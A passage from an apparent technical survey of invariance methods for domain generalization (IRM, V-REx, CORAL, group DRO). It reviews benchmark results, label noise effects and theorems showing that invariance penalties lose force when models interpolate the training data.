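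- Test-domain validation, the "oracle", picks the model with the highest accuracy on data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, and they allowed only one look at the test environment for each combination of settings.

These are the average accuracies in the 2021 version, in per cent:

| Selection rule | ERM, all seven | IRM, all seven | CORAL, all seven | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
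| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training-domain | 66.6 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Test-domain (oracle) | 68.7 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

In the paper's 2020 version, the averages under training-domain validation were 67.0 for ERM and 66.0 for IRM. The main conclusion of the 2021 version is that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point. This is true for two of the selection rules, but CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant, and advise practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL.

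Under training-domain validation, DomainNet accounts for 1.0 of the 1.2 points by which IRM trails ERM on average. IRM scored 33.9% on that dataset and ERM 40.9%, while the two methods were nearly level on the other six.

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Replacing ResNet-18, a standard image network, with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, about twice the largest gain any specialised algorithm achieved over ERM. Some earlier papers had used ResNet-18, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give this as one reason their ERM baseline beat the best published results on average. It is less clear why ERM does so well in new environments. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tested whether an established theory of domain adaptation explains this, and found that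 it does not do so closely.

The near-ties are limited evidence against penalties, for two reasons. First, the hyperparameter search can set most of the algorithms' penalties close to zero, which makes them behave like ERM. If training-domain validation selects small penalties, the results will resemble ERM's whether or not a larger penalty would have helped. Second, DomainBed does not test scarce data. Earlier work on Rotated MNIST used only 1,000 digits, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz divided the full dataset among the environments because they considered it unrealistic to restrict the training data artificially.

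### Choosing the penalty without test data

The Colored MNIST columns show how much IRM depends on the selection rule. With the oracle, IRM is about ten points ahead of ERM. With training-domain validation, the lead is half a point. (These scores average over three choices of test environment, so they are not comparable with the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for the hardest choice.)

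Leave-one-domain-out validation seems closer to the aim of invariance, but it needs more environments than Colored MNIST has. One of the three is the test environment and another is held out for validation, so each trial model trains on a single environment, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete. Choosing a rule requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, and anyone who claims that a method works on new environments should state that assumption. This is a fair criticism of IRM, which was proposed without a rule that works on its best-known example. But it doesn't show that no good rule exists. The oracle improved ERM by about two points as well, so better selection rules could help every method.

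*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud et al., 2021) shows how large this effect can be. The study compared ERM with seven other methods, including IRM, V-REx, CORAL and group DRO. One task was to predict which of 30,680 intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using their first 48 hours of data, with regions of the United States as the environments. The other was to diagnose chest X-rays from four public datasets, with a dataset from outside the United States as the test environment. The study scored models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

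On the unmodified X-rays, no method consistently beat ERM. For eight diagnoses together, ERM scored 0.862, IRM 0.857 and the weakest method 0.794. For pneumonia alone, CORAL scored 0.756 and ERM 0.718, but ERM's score varied a lot between runs. The unmodified intensive-care data were a poor test, because ERM did as well on the test region as a model trained there. A strong invariance penalty reduced accuracy on these data, and the best choice was to weaken it until the method became ERM.

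Zhang and colleagues then added a spurious feature to the intensive-care data. The feature was a copy of the label, flipped with a probability that differed by 0.1 from one training region to the next. In the test region the flip probability was 0.9, which reversed the correlation. They tried two selection rules, one using held-out data from the training regions and one using a separate validation region where the flip probability was 0.5.

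| Mean flip probability in training | ERM, training regions | IRM, training regions | ERM, validation region | IRM, validation region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
| 0.3 | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.697 | 0.748 |
| 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

Without the added feature, ERM scored about 0.88. Zhang and colleagues found that invariance methods significantly outperformed ERM only when the spurious correlation was extreme, as in the top row. Even there, the best method under training-region selection scored only 0.400, which is worse than chance.

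In the top row, the selection rule mattered far more than the penalty. Choosing settings on the validation region raised ERM from 0.305 to 0.678, while switching from ERM to IRM added about 0.05 under either rule. The flip probability of 0.5 in the validation region makes the feature useless there, so models that ignore it score better. Someone who can obtain such a region gets most of the benefit without an invariance penalty, but obtaining one is hard because it requires knowing roughly which correlation will fail.

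The penalties did similarly or worse on other real data. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the WILDS benchmark, which covers seven real-world datasets of images, text and molecular graphs. Neither IRM nor CORAL improved on ERM, and on the tumour-detection dataset both were more than ten percentage points less accurate.

### Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorems

Benchmarks do not show whether IRM fails because of poor tuning or because of its objective. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied the objective directly in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They assumed infinite data from each training environment, so none of the failures they found comes from a small sample.

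Their model generates each example in three steps. It draws a label $y$, which is $+1$ with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. It then draws core features $z_c$ and environmental features $z_e$, which the model never shows directly:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\; \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\; \sigma_e^2 I)$$

Finally, it produces the observed input $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ loses no information. For a photograph, $z_c$ might describe the animal, $z_e$ the background, and $x$ the pixels. The mean $\mu_c$ is the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary. The target is the "optimal invariant predictor", which recovers $z_c$ from $x$ and is the best classifier that uses $z_c$ alone.

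Suppose $f$ is linear, there are $E$ training environments, and the environmental features $z_e$ have $d_e$ dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, apart from degenerate cases, the solution to the IRM problem is the optimal invariant predictor if and only if $E > d_e$. With $d_e$ or fewer environments, the solution is a classifier that uses environmental features.

A predictor can satisfy the IRM constraint using only spurious features. Suppose there is one core feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and two spurious, environmental features, each with variance 1. (Means are for $y = +1$, and both labels are equally likely.) The environmental means are (2, 1) in one training environment and (1, 2) in the other. Neither environmental feature is invariant on its own, but their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both environments. For two Gaussian classes with opposite means, the best coefficient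 is twice the mean divided by the variance, so the best coefficient on the sum is 3 in both environments, and the sum satisfies the constraint.

The next table gives the error rates of three rules, all of which satisfy the constraint. In the last column, the environmental means have changed sign to (−2, −1).

| Features used | Error in both training environments | Error when the correlation reverses |
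| --- | --- | --- |
| Core feature alone | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Sum of the environmental features alone | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| Core feature and the sum | 1.0% | 93.2% |

Of the rules that satisfy the constraint, IRM chooses the last, which has the lowest risk. ERM learns the same rule from pooled data with equal amounts from each environment, because the two environments are mirror images of each other. The middle row illustrates a further theorem. When there are too few environments, a rule that uses only environmental features can satisfy the constraint and still beat the optimal invariant predictor on the training environments.

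In a third training environment with means (2, 2), the best coefficient on the sum would be 4, showing that the sum is not invariant. No other combination of the two environmental features works in all three environments, so IRM would have to drop both features. In general, each new environment rules out one such combination, so the number of environments must exceed the number of environmental features. Images could therefore require a very large number of environments. The guarantee in the original IRM paper has even stricter requirements, and the paper had no matching result for the case of too few environments.

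**The non-linear case.** One might hope that a flexible representation makes things easier. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed the opposite by constructing a predictor that nearly satisfies the penalty but fails on distant test data. The construction goes as follows:

1. Draw a ball around each point where a training environment's features $z_e$ are centred, one for each label. In high dimensions nearly all Gaussian noise lies at about the same distance from its mean, so a ball slightly larger than that distance contains nearly all the training data for its centre.
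2. Inside the balls, let the representation output only the core features $z_c$.
3. Outside the balls, let it output both $z_c$ and $z_e$.
4. Put the classifier that ERM would learn on top of this representation.

On the training data this predictor is almost identical to the optimal invariant predictor. When $\sigma_e^2 = 1$, the fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1,\, (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

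where $\epsilon > 1$ controls the size of the balls. With $\epsilon = 1.5$, the bound is about 4% for 100 environmental features and about $3 \times 10^{-14}$ for 1,000. The invariance penalty shrinks with the square of $p_\epsilon$, so it is practically zero. On the few points outside the balls, the predictor matches ERM and has a lower risk than the invariant predictor, so the full objective may even prefer it.

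In a test environment whose mean is far from all the training means, nearly all the data fall outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlation also reverses strongly enough, and the training environments were similar enough for ERM to rely on it, the error exceeds 97.5% minus a small term. The result also applies to several alternatives to IRM, including V-REx. Scarce data make the problem worse, because the number of examples needed to distinguish this predictor from the invariant one grows exponentially with $d_e$.

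The theorem proves that the objective permits a bad solution, not that training finds it. A network would have to learn to detect when an input is far from the training data and then switch features, and the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent does this. The theorems also don't show that ERM works, since it fails just as badly when the correlation reverses. They support the narrower claim that a penalty on a handful of environments may protect no better than ERM.

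### Whether the benchmarks can show an advantage

One objection to the results on DomainBed and WILDS is that an invariance penalty is meant to help when a spurious correlation changes or reverses between training and test, and the benchmarks may not contain such a correlation. Without one, ignoring spurious features doesn't improve accuracy, and a penalty can be expected to do no better than tie with ERM. DomainBed mostly tests whether a network trained on some styles of picture can recognise objects in another style. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who introduced DomainBed, doubted that a network should be able to classify cartoons after seeing only photographs.

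Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built the *Spawrious* benchmark to fill this gap. They used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In the "one-to-one" version, each breed has its own usual background, which appears in 97% of its pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other. At test, the breeds appear against other breeds' usual backgrounds. In the "many-to-many" version, each pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds in training, and the pairs swap backgrounds at test. Each version has three levels of difficulty, which makes six splits in total. The table gives average accuracy over all six, with settings chosen on data from the training environments.

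| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 63.1% | 70.2% |
| IRM | 60.6% | 71.9% |
| Group DRO | 63.5% | 72.6% |
| CORAL | 70.8% | 77.5% |

All the methods scored 98% to 99% on new images from the training environments, so the errors come from the change of background. Without using test data for tuning, CORAL beat ERM by more than seven points with either network. That gap is much larger than any in DomainBed's averages over all seven datasets, which is good evidence that the choice of benchmark had hidden a real difference between methods.

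These results give IRM little support. It was behind ERM with the smaller network and slightly ahead with the larger one. That small lead depends on a single split, many-to-many medium, where IRM was almost 15 points better. Averaged over the other five splits, it was slightly worse than ERM. CORAL may suit this benchmark because every breed is equally common in every environment, so matching the feature distributions does not penalise the features of the dogs, whereas it would penalise the core feature in the three-variable example. The design is also somewhat biased against ERM, since Lynch and colleagues used ERM's performance to decide which combinations counted as easy, medium or hard.

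Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, asked which benchmarks measure what people use them to measure. They started from a disagreement. In published results, the best method on Waterbirds, which retrains the last layer of an ERM model, was the second worst on NICO++, a benchmark of objects in different contexts. They proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark:

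- ERM should do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark should rank methods in the same way as other benchmarks where the spurious correlation causes a similar amount of difficulty.

The last requirement needs a measure of that difficulty. Bell and colleagues train one model with ERM and another with extra weight on the rare groups, and compare how well they predict the labels $Y$ of the worst test group from its inputs $X$:

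$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X,\, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y \mid X,\, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

A high $K$ means that discouraging a model from using the spurious feature helps a lot. $K$ was 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA, a dataset of faces in which hair colour correlates with gender. It was −0.01 for ImageNetBG, which varies the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures, and −0.47 for NICO++. ImageNetBG failed all three requirements, and MultiNLI, a language benchmark that researchers had adapted for this purpose, failed the third.

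These tests concern groups present in the training data, and Bell and colleagues did not check whether correlations reverse in a new environment, so the study supports the reply only indirectly. It confirms that some popular benchmarks cannot distinguish a method that resists spurious features from one that does not. The methods that did consistently well across benchmarks were group DRO and several ways of reweighting or resampling the data, most of them simple, rather than invariance penalties.

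The same results can also support ERM. Requiring ERM to fail makes sense for a benchmark that compares remedies, but it doesn't show how common such failures are. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, models do worse on some regions than on others. Its $K$ was low, which suggests that spurious correlations are not the main reason.

By 2025 the debate had shifted further from algorithms to datasets. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) noted that on many benchmarks the models most accurate on the training distribution are also the most accurate on the new one. If a harmful spurious correlation had changed, the models that exploited it most should have lost the most accuracy. They derived conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and found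 that on most of the benchmarks they examined, accuracy on the two distributions still rose together. ERM remains strong on the standard benchmarks, but these are therefore weak evidence about problems where a correlation reverses.

### Label noise

If ERM does well on real data because labels are close to a fixed function of the input, wrong labels should weaken it. Qiao and Low (2024) analysed this case for finite samples in *Understanding Domain Generalization* and found that label noise makes ERM rely more on spurious features.

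In Colored MNIST, for example, a preference for small weights favours colour over shape. To fit every training label, a network that relies on shape has to memorise the 25% of examples whose labels were flipped, which requires larger weights. A network that relies on colour has to memorise only 15%, because the colours were assigned using the labels after flipping.

This depends on the spurious feature agreeing with the wrong labels. If colour instead matched the true digit class 85% of the time, independently of the flips, it would disagree with 32.5% of the training labels. A model that started from shape would then again have fewer labels left to fit than one that started from colour, though the difference would be smaller than without noise.

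According to Qiao and Low, some invariance methods resist fitting noisy labels even though nobody designed them to. For IRMv1 one can see this from the penalty. With the logistic loss, the gradient for one environment is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\, \sigma(-m_i)$$

where $m_i$ is the network's output for example $i$, with its sign chosen so that a positive value is correct, and $\sigma(-m_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. Correct and incorrect predictions contribute with opposite signs. A shape rule that is right 75% of the time and always 75% confident has a gradient of exactly zero. If the network memorised the flipped labels too, with the same confidence, nothing would cancel. The squared gradient would be about 0.075, and multiplying by the weight of 91,257 from the original experiment gives a penalty of nearly 6,900, against a saving of 0.27 in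 the loss.

The resistance disappears if the network becomes confident enough. With $m_i = 20$ for every example, including the flipped ones, the same weighted penalty is about $10^{-10}$.

In Qiao and Low's synthetic experiments, robustness to label noise reduced reliance on spurious features and improved accuracy in new environments. On real benchmarks, however, it did not necessarily lead to better results than ERM. They conjecture that spurious correlations harm ERM less in practice than in the synthetic cases.

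## The case for limiting the fit: penalties lose their force at zero training error

If a model fits every training example, it makes no errors in any training environment, whatever features it uses, so an invariance penalty has no differences between environments to penalise. Some researchers therefore think the fit has to be limited whichever method one uses.

For IRMv1 with squared loss, the algebra is short. The gradient for an environment with $n_e$ examples is

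$$\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi) = \frac{2}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\big(\Phi(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\Phi(x_i)$$

When a model interpolates the training data, every bracket is zero, so the penalty is zero in every environment. In Irma's example with $n = 2$, the true rule ($s = 0$) and the minimum-norm solution ($s = 11/101$) both have zero risk and zero penalty, so the IRMv1 objective is zero for both at every $\lambda$. A preference for small weights then selects $s = 11/101$, as it does under ERM.

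The original IRM constraint has the same weakness on a finite sample. Arjovsky and colleagues show that a linear rule $v$ satisfies it if and only if $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in every training environment. An interpolating rule meets this condition because the gradient itself is zero. The variance term in V-REx is also zero because all the risks are zero, and no group has a high loss for group DRO to reduce.

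The penalty vanishes only on examples the model has fitted. On the new input $x_1 = (0, 1)$ at $e = 1$, the minimum-norm rule is badly wrong and its gradient is far from zero, while the true rule's gradient is still zero. Held-out data can therefore distinguish two rules that look identical on the training data.

### The penalty under logistic loss

Logistic loss never reaches zero at finite weights, so the penalty shrinks but does not vanish. Suppose a network favours the correct label by the same output $m$ on every example. The last column multiplies the penalty by 91,257, the weight from the Colored MNIST experiment.

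| Output $m$ | Loss | Penalty | Weighted penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.072 | 6,600 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0011 | 102 |
| 10 | $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | $2.1\times10^{-7}$ | 0.019 |
| 20 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | $1.7\times10^{-15}$ | $1.6\times10^{-10}$ |

At $m = 20$, even a weight this large leaves the penalty smaller than the loss. But $m = 20$ is harder to reach, because the weighted penalty peaks at about 7,100 near $m = 1.3$. A network whose outputs start small has to get past that peak, which may partly explain why the Colored MNIST network did not interpolate.

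Wald and colleagues proved a sharper result for linear classifiers on separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier labels without error. They added a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the IRMv1 objective, then let its coefficient shrink to zero. In the limit, the classifier has the same direction as the maximum-margin classifier for the pooled data, as does the ERM solution. This happens because the weights must grow without bound to bring the loss to zero, and once they are large, a classifier with a larger margin has both a lower loss and a lower IRMv1 penalty.

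This result concerns the minimisers of the objective. Gradient descent could end elsewhere, since the IRMv1 objective is not convex. In Wald and colleagues' simulations, however, IRMv1 without any weight penalty also came very close to the maximum-margin classifier, and so did V-REx. (Later work, such as *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, modifies the penalty to make it useful in large networks.)

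### Larger models and worst-group error

Sagawa and colleagues studied the same problem with a simpler remedy, reweighting. It multiplies the loss on each example by $1/\hat p_g$, where $\hat p_g$ is the fraction of the training set in that example's group, so that every group contributes equally. On Waterbirds, this gives each picture of a waterbird on land a weight of about 86.

They trained models of increasing size with this objective. For CelebA, where the task is to classify hair as blond or not, they used a small convolutional network and raised its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, computed between 1 and 10,000 random features from the output, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

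| Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, interpolating networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, interpolating models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error, by contrast, fell as model size increased on both datasets. The large models had their highest errors on the smallest groups, blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, even though they had fitted every training example from those groups.

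Two further results suggest that what matters is how closely a model fits the training data, rather than how many parameters it has. Stronger regularisation lowered the worst-group error of over-parametrised models, though it raised their average error somewhat, and it had little effect on small models. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size. A small model therefore also needs an objective that gives rare groups more weight, and that objective works only while the training error is above zero.

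Sagawa and colleagues reproduced the pattern on artificial data with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in majority groups, where the spurious attribute agrees with the label. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to reach zero training error, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When they replaced the spurious features with uninformative noise, the problem disappeared and the best model was over-parametrised.

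The harm depended on the balance between majority and minority examples and on the noise in the features. With equal numbers of majority and minority examples, over-parametrised models had a lower worst-group error than any smaller model. Over-parametrisation hurt only when the spurious features were at least as informative about the spurious attribute as the core features were about the label.

### Why the spurious feature needs less memorisation

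They attribute this to training favouring the solution that memorises the fewest examples. They made this precise in a linear model whose inputs are one core feature, one spurious feature and a large number $N$ of pure noise features. When $N$ is far larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so adding weight along one example's noise vector changes almost only that example's prediction. The model can memorise examples this way, but each one it memorises increases the norm of the weights.

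Suppose 950 of 1,000 training examples belong to the majority groups, and the spurious feature is almost free of noise. A model that relies on this feature fits the majority immediately and has to memorise the other 50 examples. Suppose also that the core feature has mean $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the label, and variance 1. Its sign is wrong for about 16% of all examples, so a model that relies on it has to memorise roughly 160, most of them from the majority. The minimum-norm solution therefore relies on the spurious feature. With 300 minority examples instead of 50, relying on the core feature would require less memorisation.

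Sagawa and colleagues showed that some separating models that use the spurious feature have a squared norm that grows only with the number of minority examples, while every separating model that ignores the feature has a squared norm that grows with the size of the whole training set. The same counting argument explains why flipped labels favour the use of colour on Colored MNIST.

They also proved that the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 when $N$ is large enough, the spurious feature has very little noise and at most one training example in 2,001 is from the minority. For one such choice of the parameters, reweighting gives a worst-group error below 1/4 if the noise features are removed and the data are unlimited. The theorem requires at least 100 minority examples, and therefore more than 200,000 examples in total. These constants are probably much stricter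 than necessary, because the effect also appeared in the artificial data with a minority of 10%.

### Subsampling against reweighting

If the problem is that using the core feature requires memorising many majority examples, one remedy is to discard some of them. Subsampling randomly reduces every group to the size of the smallest before training with ordinary ERM. This kept 3.4% of the CelebA training set and 4.6% of Waterbirds (56 images from each of the four groups).

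With subsampling, larger models had lower average and worst-group errors on all three datasets. On CelebA, an over-parametrised network trained on the subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network. Their average errors were almost the same (11.1% and 11.3%).

Reweighting and subsampling both balance the groups, but they have different effects once the model can interpolate the training data. With logistic loss, the maximum-margin classifier is the same whatever the weights, because a weight only multiplies a loss that is already approaching zero. Subsampling can change the solution because the model no longer has to fit the removed examples.

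Subsampling complicates the advice to limit the fit, because the large networks still fit all the examples that remain. It is also poorly suited to scarce data, since the size of the smallest group determines the size of the whole training set. Sagawa and colleagues concluded that there may be a tension between using an over-parametrised model and using all the data.

The failure of reweighting also depends on the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) traces the failure to losses with exponential tails, such as the logistic and cross-entropy losses. It shows that weights regain some influence on interpolating models when the loss falls off more slowly, as an inverse power of the margin. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (2024) studies a minimum-norm interpolator that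 gives minority examples an adjustment weight. A larger weight made the interpolator more robust but less accurate on average. These results left open whether a well-designed interpolating method could be invariant.

### Wald and colleagues' theorem

Wald and colleagues showed that in some problems no such method can succeed. Their model of an environment is simple. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has $d$ dimensions:

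$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta\,\mu_s,\; \sigma^2 I)$$

The core direction $\mu_c$ has length $r_c$, and the spurious direction $\mu_s$, perpendicular to it, has length $r_s$. Only $\theta$, a number between $-1$ and $1$, differs between environments. The training set has $N$ examples, $N_1$ from an environment with $\theta_1 = 1$ and $N_2$ from another with $\theta_2$. The learner is given each example's environment.

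The task is to find a linear classifier $w$ with a low robust error, the highest error over all values of $\theta$ from $-1$ to 1. In this model, several common definitions of invariance, including the one behind V-REx, reduce to the condition that $w$ is perpendicular to $\mu_s$. A classifier separates the data with normalised margin $\gamma$ if every training example satisfies

$$\frac{y_i\, w^\top x_i}{\|w\|} > \gamma\sqrt{\sigma^2 d}$$

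The right side is $\gamma$ times the typical length of the noise in one input.

The theorem applies to any sample sizes above 65, any positive $\gamma$ up to $1/(4\sqrt N)$, any target error $\epsilon > 0$ and any $\theta_2$ above $-N_1\gamma/\sqrt{288N_2}$. For each such choice there are values of $r_c$, $r_s$, $\sigma$ and $d > N$ for which all of the following hold, each with probability at least 99%:

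1. Invariance is attainable. A two-stage algorithm that does not interpolate has a robust error below $\epsilon$.
2. Interpolation is attainable. The average of $y_i x_i$ over the training set separates the data with a margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
3. Interpolation precludes invariance. If $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ point in random directions, every classifier that a method learns from the data and that separates them with margin $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least 1/2.

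Sagawa and colleagues' theorem covers only the maximum-margin classifier, but the last claim here covers all learning rules, including those with an invariance penalty.

The theorem allows a classifier to be both interpolating and invariant, and $w = \mu_c$ is such a classifier in these problems. Its robust error is at most $\epsilon$, so if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(100N)$, it classifies the whole training set correctly with probability above 99%. Its margin is also reasonably large, of order $1/\sqrt N$ when $\gamma$ is of that order. But the learner doesn't know $\mu_c$ and can't use the data to distinguish this classifier from many other interpolating classifiers with similar or larger margins.

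### Why the data cannot identify it

The first of the proof's two steps shows that only the part of $w$ built from the training examples matters. The examples span at most $N$ of the $d$ dimensions. Given the data, the part of $\mu_c$ outside that span is equally likely to point in any of the remaining directions, so the part of $w$ outside the span can align with it only by chance. For a $w$ of length 1, that part's inner product with $\mu_c$ is only about $r_c/\sqrt d$. The same is true of $\mu_s$. For large $d$ one can therefore write $w = \sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i$, with one weight $\beta_i$ per training example.

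The remaining step shows that a weighted sum of this kind must use the spurious feature. Each input is mostly noise, and noise vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the score of example $i$ comes almost entirely from its own term. A positive margin therefore forces every $\beta_i$ to be positive. Writing $B_1$ and $B_2$ for the sums of the weights in the two environments, we have approximately

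$$w^\top\mu_c \approx r_c^2\,(B_1 + B_2), \qquad w^\top\mu_s \approx r_s^2\,(B_1 + \theta_2 B_2)$$

When $\theta_2 = 0$, invariance requires $B_1 = 0$, but interpolation makes every term of $B_1$ positive, so an interpolating classifier cannot be invariant. If $w^\top\mu_s$ is at least as large as $w^\top\mu_c$, the two signals cancel at some negative $\theta$, where the error is 1/2.

For example, let $N_1 = 800$, $N_2 = 100$, $\theta_2 = 0$ and $r_s = 2r_c$, and treat the examples as exactly perpendicular unit vectors. The largest margin the theorem allows is $\gamma = 1/120$, so $B_1$ is at least $800/120 \approx 6.7$. If $w$ has length 1, the squared weights sum to 1, which limits $B_2$ to about 9.7. The ratio of $w^\top\mu_s$ to $w^\top\mu_c$ is then at least $4 \times 6.7/16.4 \approx 1.6$, so every classifier with this margin fails. For the maximum-margin classifier, which weights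 all the examples equally, the ratio is about 3.6.

### Imposing invariance on held-out data

Wald and colleagues' algorithm avoids the problem by fitting many dimensions without an invariance constraint and imposing invariance later, when only two numbers remain to be chosen. It starts by splitting each environment's data in half.

- **Training stage.** On one half, compute a separate classifier for each environment, $w_e$, as the average of $y_i x_i$.
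- **Post-processing stage.** On the other half, choose $v_1$ and $v_2$ in the combined classifier $v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2$. The choice maximises the average of label times score, subject to the condition that positive examples receive the same average score in both environments. The larger of $v_1$ and $v_2$ in absolute value must equal 1.

Suppose $\theta_2 = 1/2$. Apart from noise, $w_1$ is $\mu_c + \mu_s$ and $w_2$ is $\mu_c + \tfrac12\mu_s$. The condition on average scores requires $v_1 + \tfrac12 v_2 = 0$, which gives $v_1 = -\tfrac12$ and $v_2 = 1$. The combination is then $\tfrac12\mu_c$, with no spurious component.

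This solution puts a negative weight on every training-stage example from the environment with $\theta_1 = 1$. In the theorem's high-dimensional setting, it therefore misclassifies almost all of those examples, which no interpolating classifier could do, but it classifies new examples from the same environment correctly.

The algorithm needs enough examples in both environments. If $\theta_2 = 0$, the condition gives $v_1 = 0$, so the final classifier comes entirely from the other environment. With 800 and 100 examples and an even split, it would be an average of 50 examples, and the 800 would serve only to reveal which direction is spurious. (Wald and colleagues expect that giving the training stage more than half of the data would work better in practice.)

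The guarantee depends in the same way on $N_{\min}$, the size of the smaller environment. One condition is that $r_c^2$ is at least a constant times $\sigma^2\sqrt{d/N_{\min}}$, where the constant grows as the target error falls. With $\sigma$ and $r_c$ fixed, $N_{\min}$ must therefore grow in proportion to the dimension $d$. If $r_c$ is halved, the smaller environment needs 16 times as many examples, and extra data from the larger one can't make up for a shortfall. The environments must also differ enough in $\theta$, and the simplest version of the result requires a difference of more than 0.1.

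### The simulation and the Waterbirds test

Wald and colleagues tested the theory on data from their own model, with $N_1 = 800$, $N_2 = 100$, $\theta_2 = 0$, $r_c = 1$ and $r_s = 2$. They increased the dimension $d$ and compared ERM, their own algorithm and five invariance methods (IRMv1, V-REx, MMD, CORAL and group DRO). They repeated each run with 15 random seeds.

In low dimensions, where no method could fit all the data, the invariance methods had a much lower robust error than ERM. Beyond about 100 dimensions they began to interpolate, and their advantage shrank until they did about as badly as ERM. IRMv1 became practically identical to ERM. MMD and CORAL did not converge to the maximum-margin classifier, but they still separated the data by a clear margin and also failed to be robust. The two-stage algorithm, here with the V-REx penalty in its post-processing stage, never interpolated,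 and it found robust classifiers as the dimension $d$ grew.

In the simulation, invariance penalties worked as intended while the training error was above zero and stopped working when it reached zero. Both results support the theory, and the first agrees with Arjovsky and colleagues' success on Colored MNIST.

The Waterbirds test instead measured the gap in false negative rates between the two backgrounds, which is the difference between how often a classifier misses a waterbird on water and on land. As in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, the model was a logistic regression on random features of a pretrained network, but with 50 to 2,500 features. It began to interpolate at about 1,000 features, well below the number of training images. A penalty on the differences between the two backgrounds reduced the gap when the model had fewer than about 1,000 features and had no effect when it had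 more.

With the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the gap by a modest 20% on average at every size. Wald and colleagues used the entire training set in both stages instead of holding half of it back, so they didn't test the full algorithm. But the result suggests that fitting only two weights in the second stage can restore some of the penalty's effect even without fresh data.

### How far the theorem reaches

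The theorem covers only linear classifiers. Wald and colleagues argue that a method which fails in such a simple case is unlikely to succeed in harder ones. They believe the result extends to non-linear classifiers but have not proved it. Of the experiments above, only the one on CelebA involved training a whole neural network. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows nothing about the core direction in advance, so it does not cover network architectures or data augmentation that build in a known invariance.

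The result is also a worst case over parameters. It shows that for every sample size, interpolation fails on some problems, but not that it fails on any particular dataset. Its conditions can also be strict. The proof uses a spurious signal at least $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times as long as the core signal, although the simulation showed the failure at a factor of 2. The result holds at every value of $\theta_2$ only if $N_2$ is at most $N_1^2\gamma^2/288$. Since $N_2$ must exceed 65, this requires more than 300,000 examples from the larger environment, even at the largest margin allowed.

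With two environments of equal size, the theorem requires $\theta_2 > -1/96$ at that margin, so it does not cover a balanced pair in which the spurious correlation fully reverses ($\theta_2 = -1$). In that case, the average of $y_i x_i$ over the pooled data is $\mu_c$ plus noise, because the spurious parts cancel. This average can also separate the training data, so interpolation and invariance are compatible there. Group-balanced subsampling creates the same kind of cancellation, which helps explain why large networks could interpolate a subsample of CelebA and still do well on the worst group.

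The requirement of a positive margin looks mild, since $\gamma$ can be as small as one likes. But the parameters of the bad problem depend on $\gamma$. The smaller the margin, the stronger the spurious signal must be relative to the core signal:

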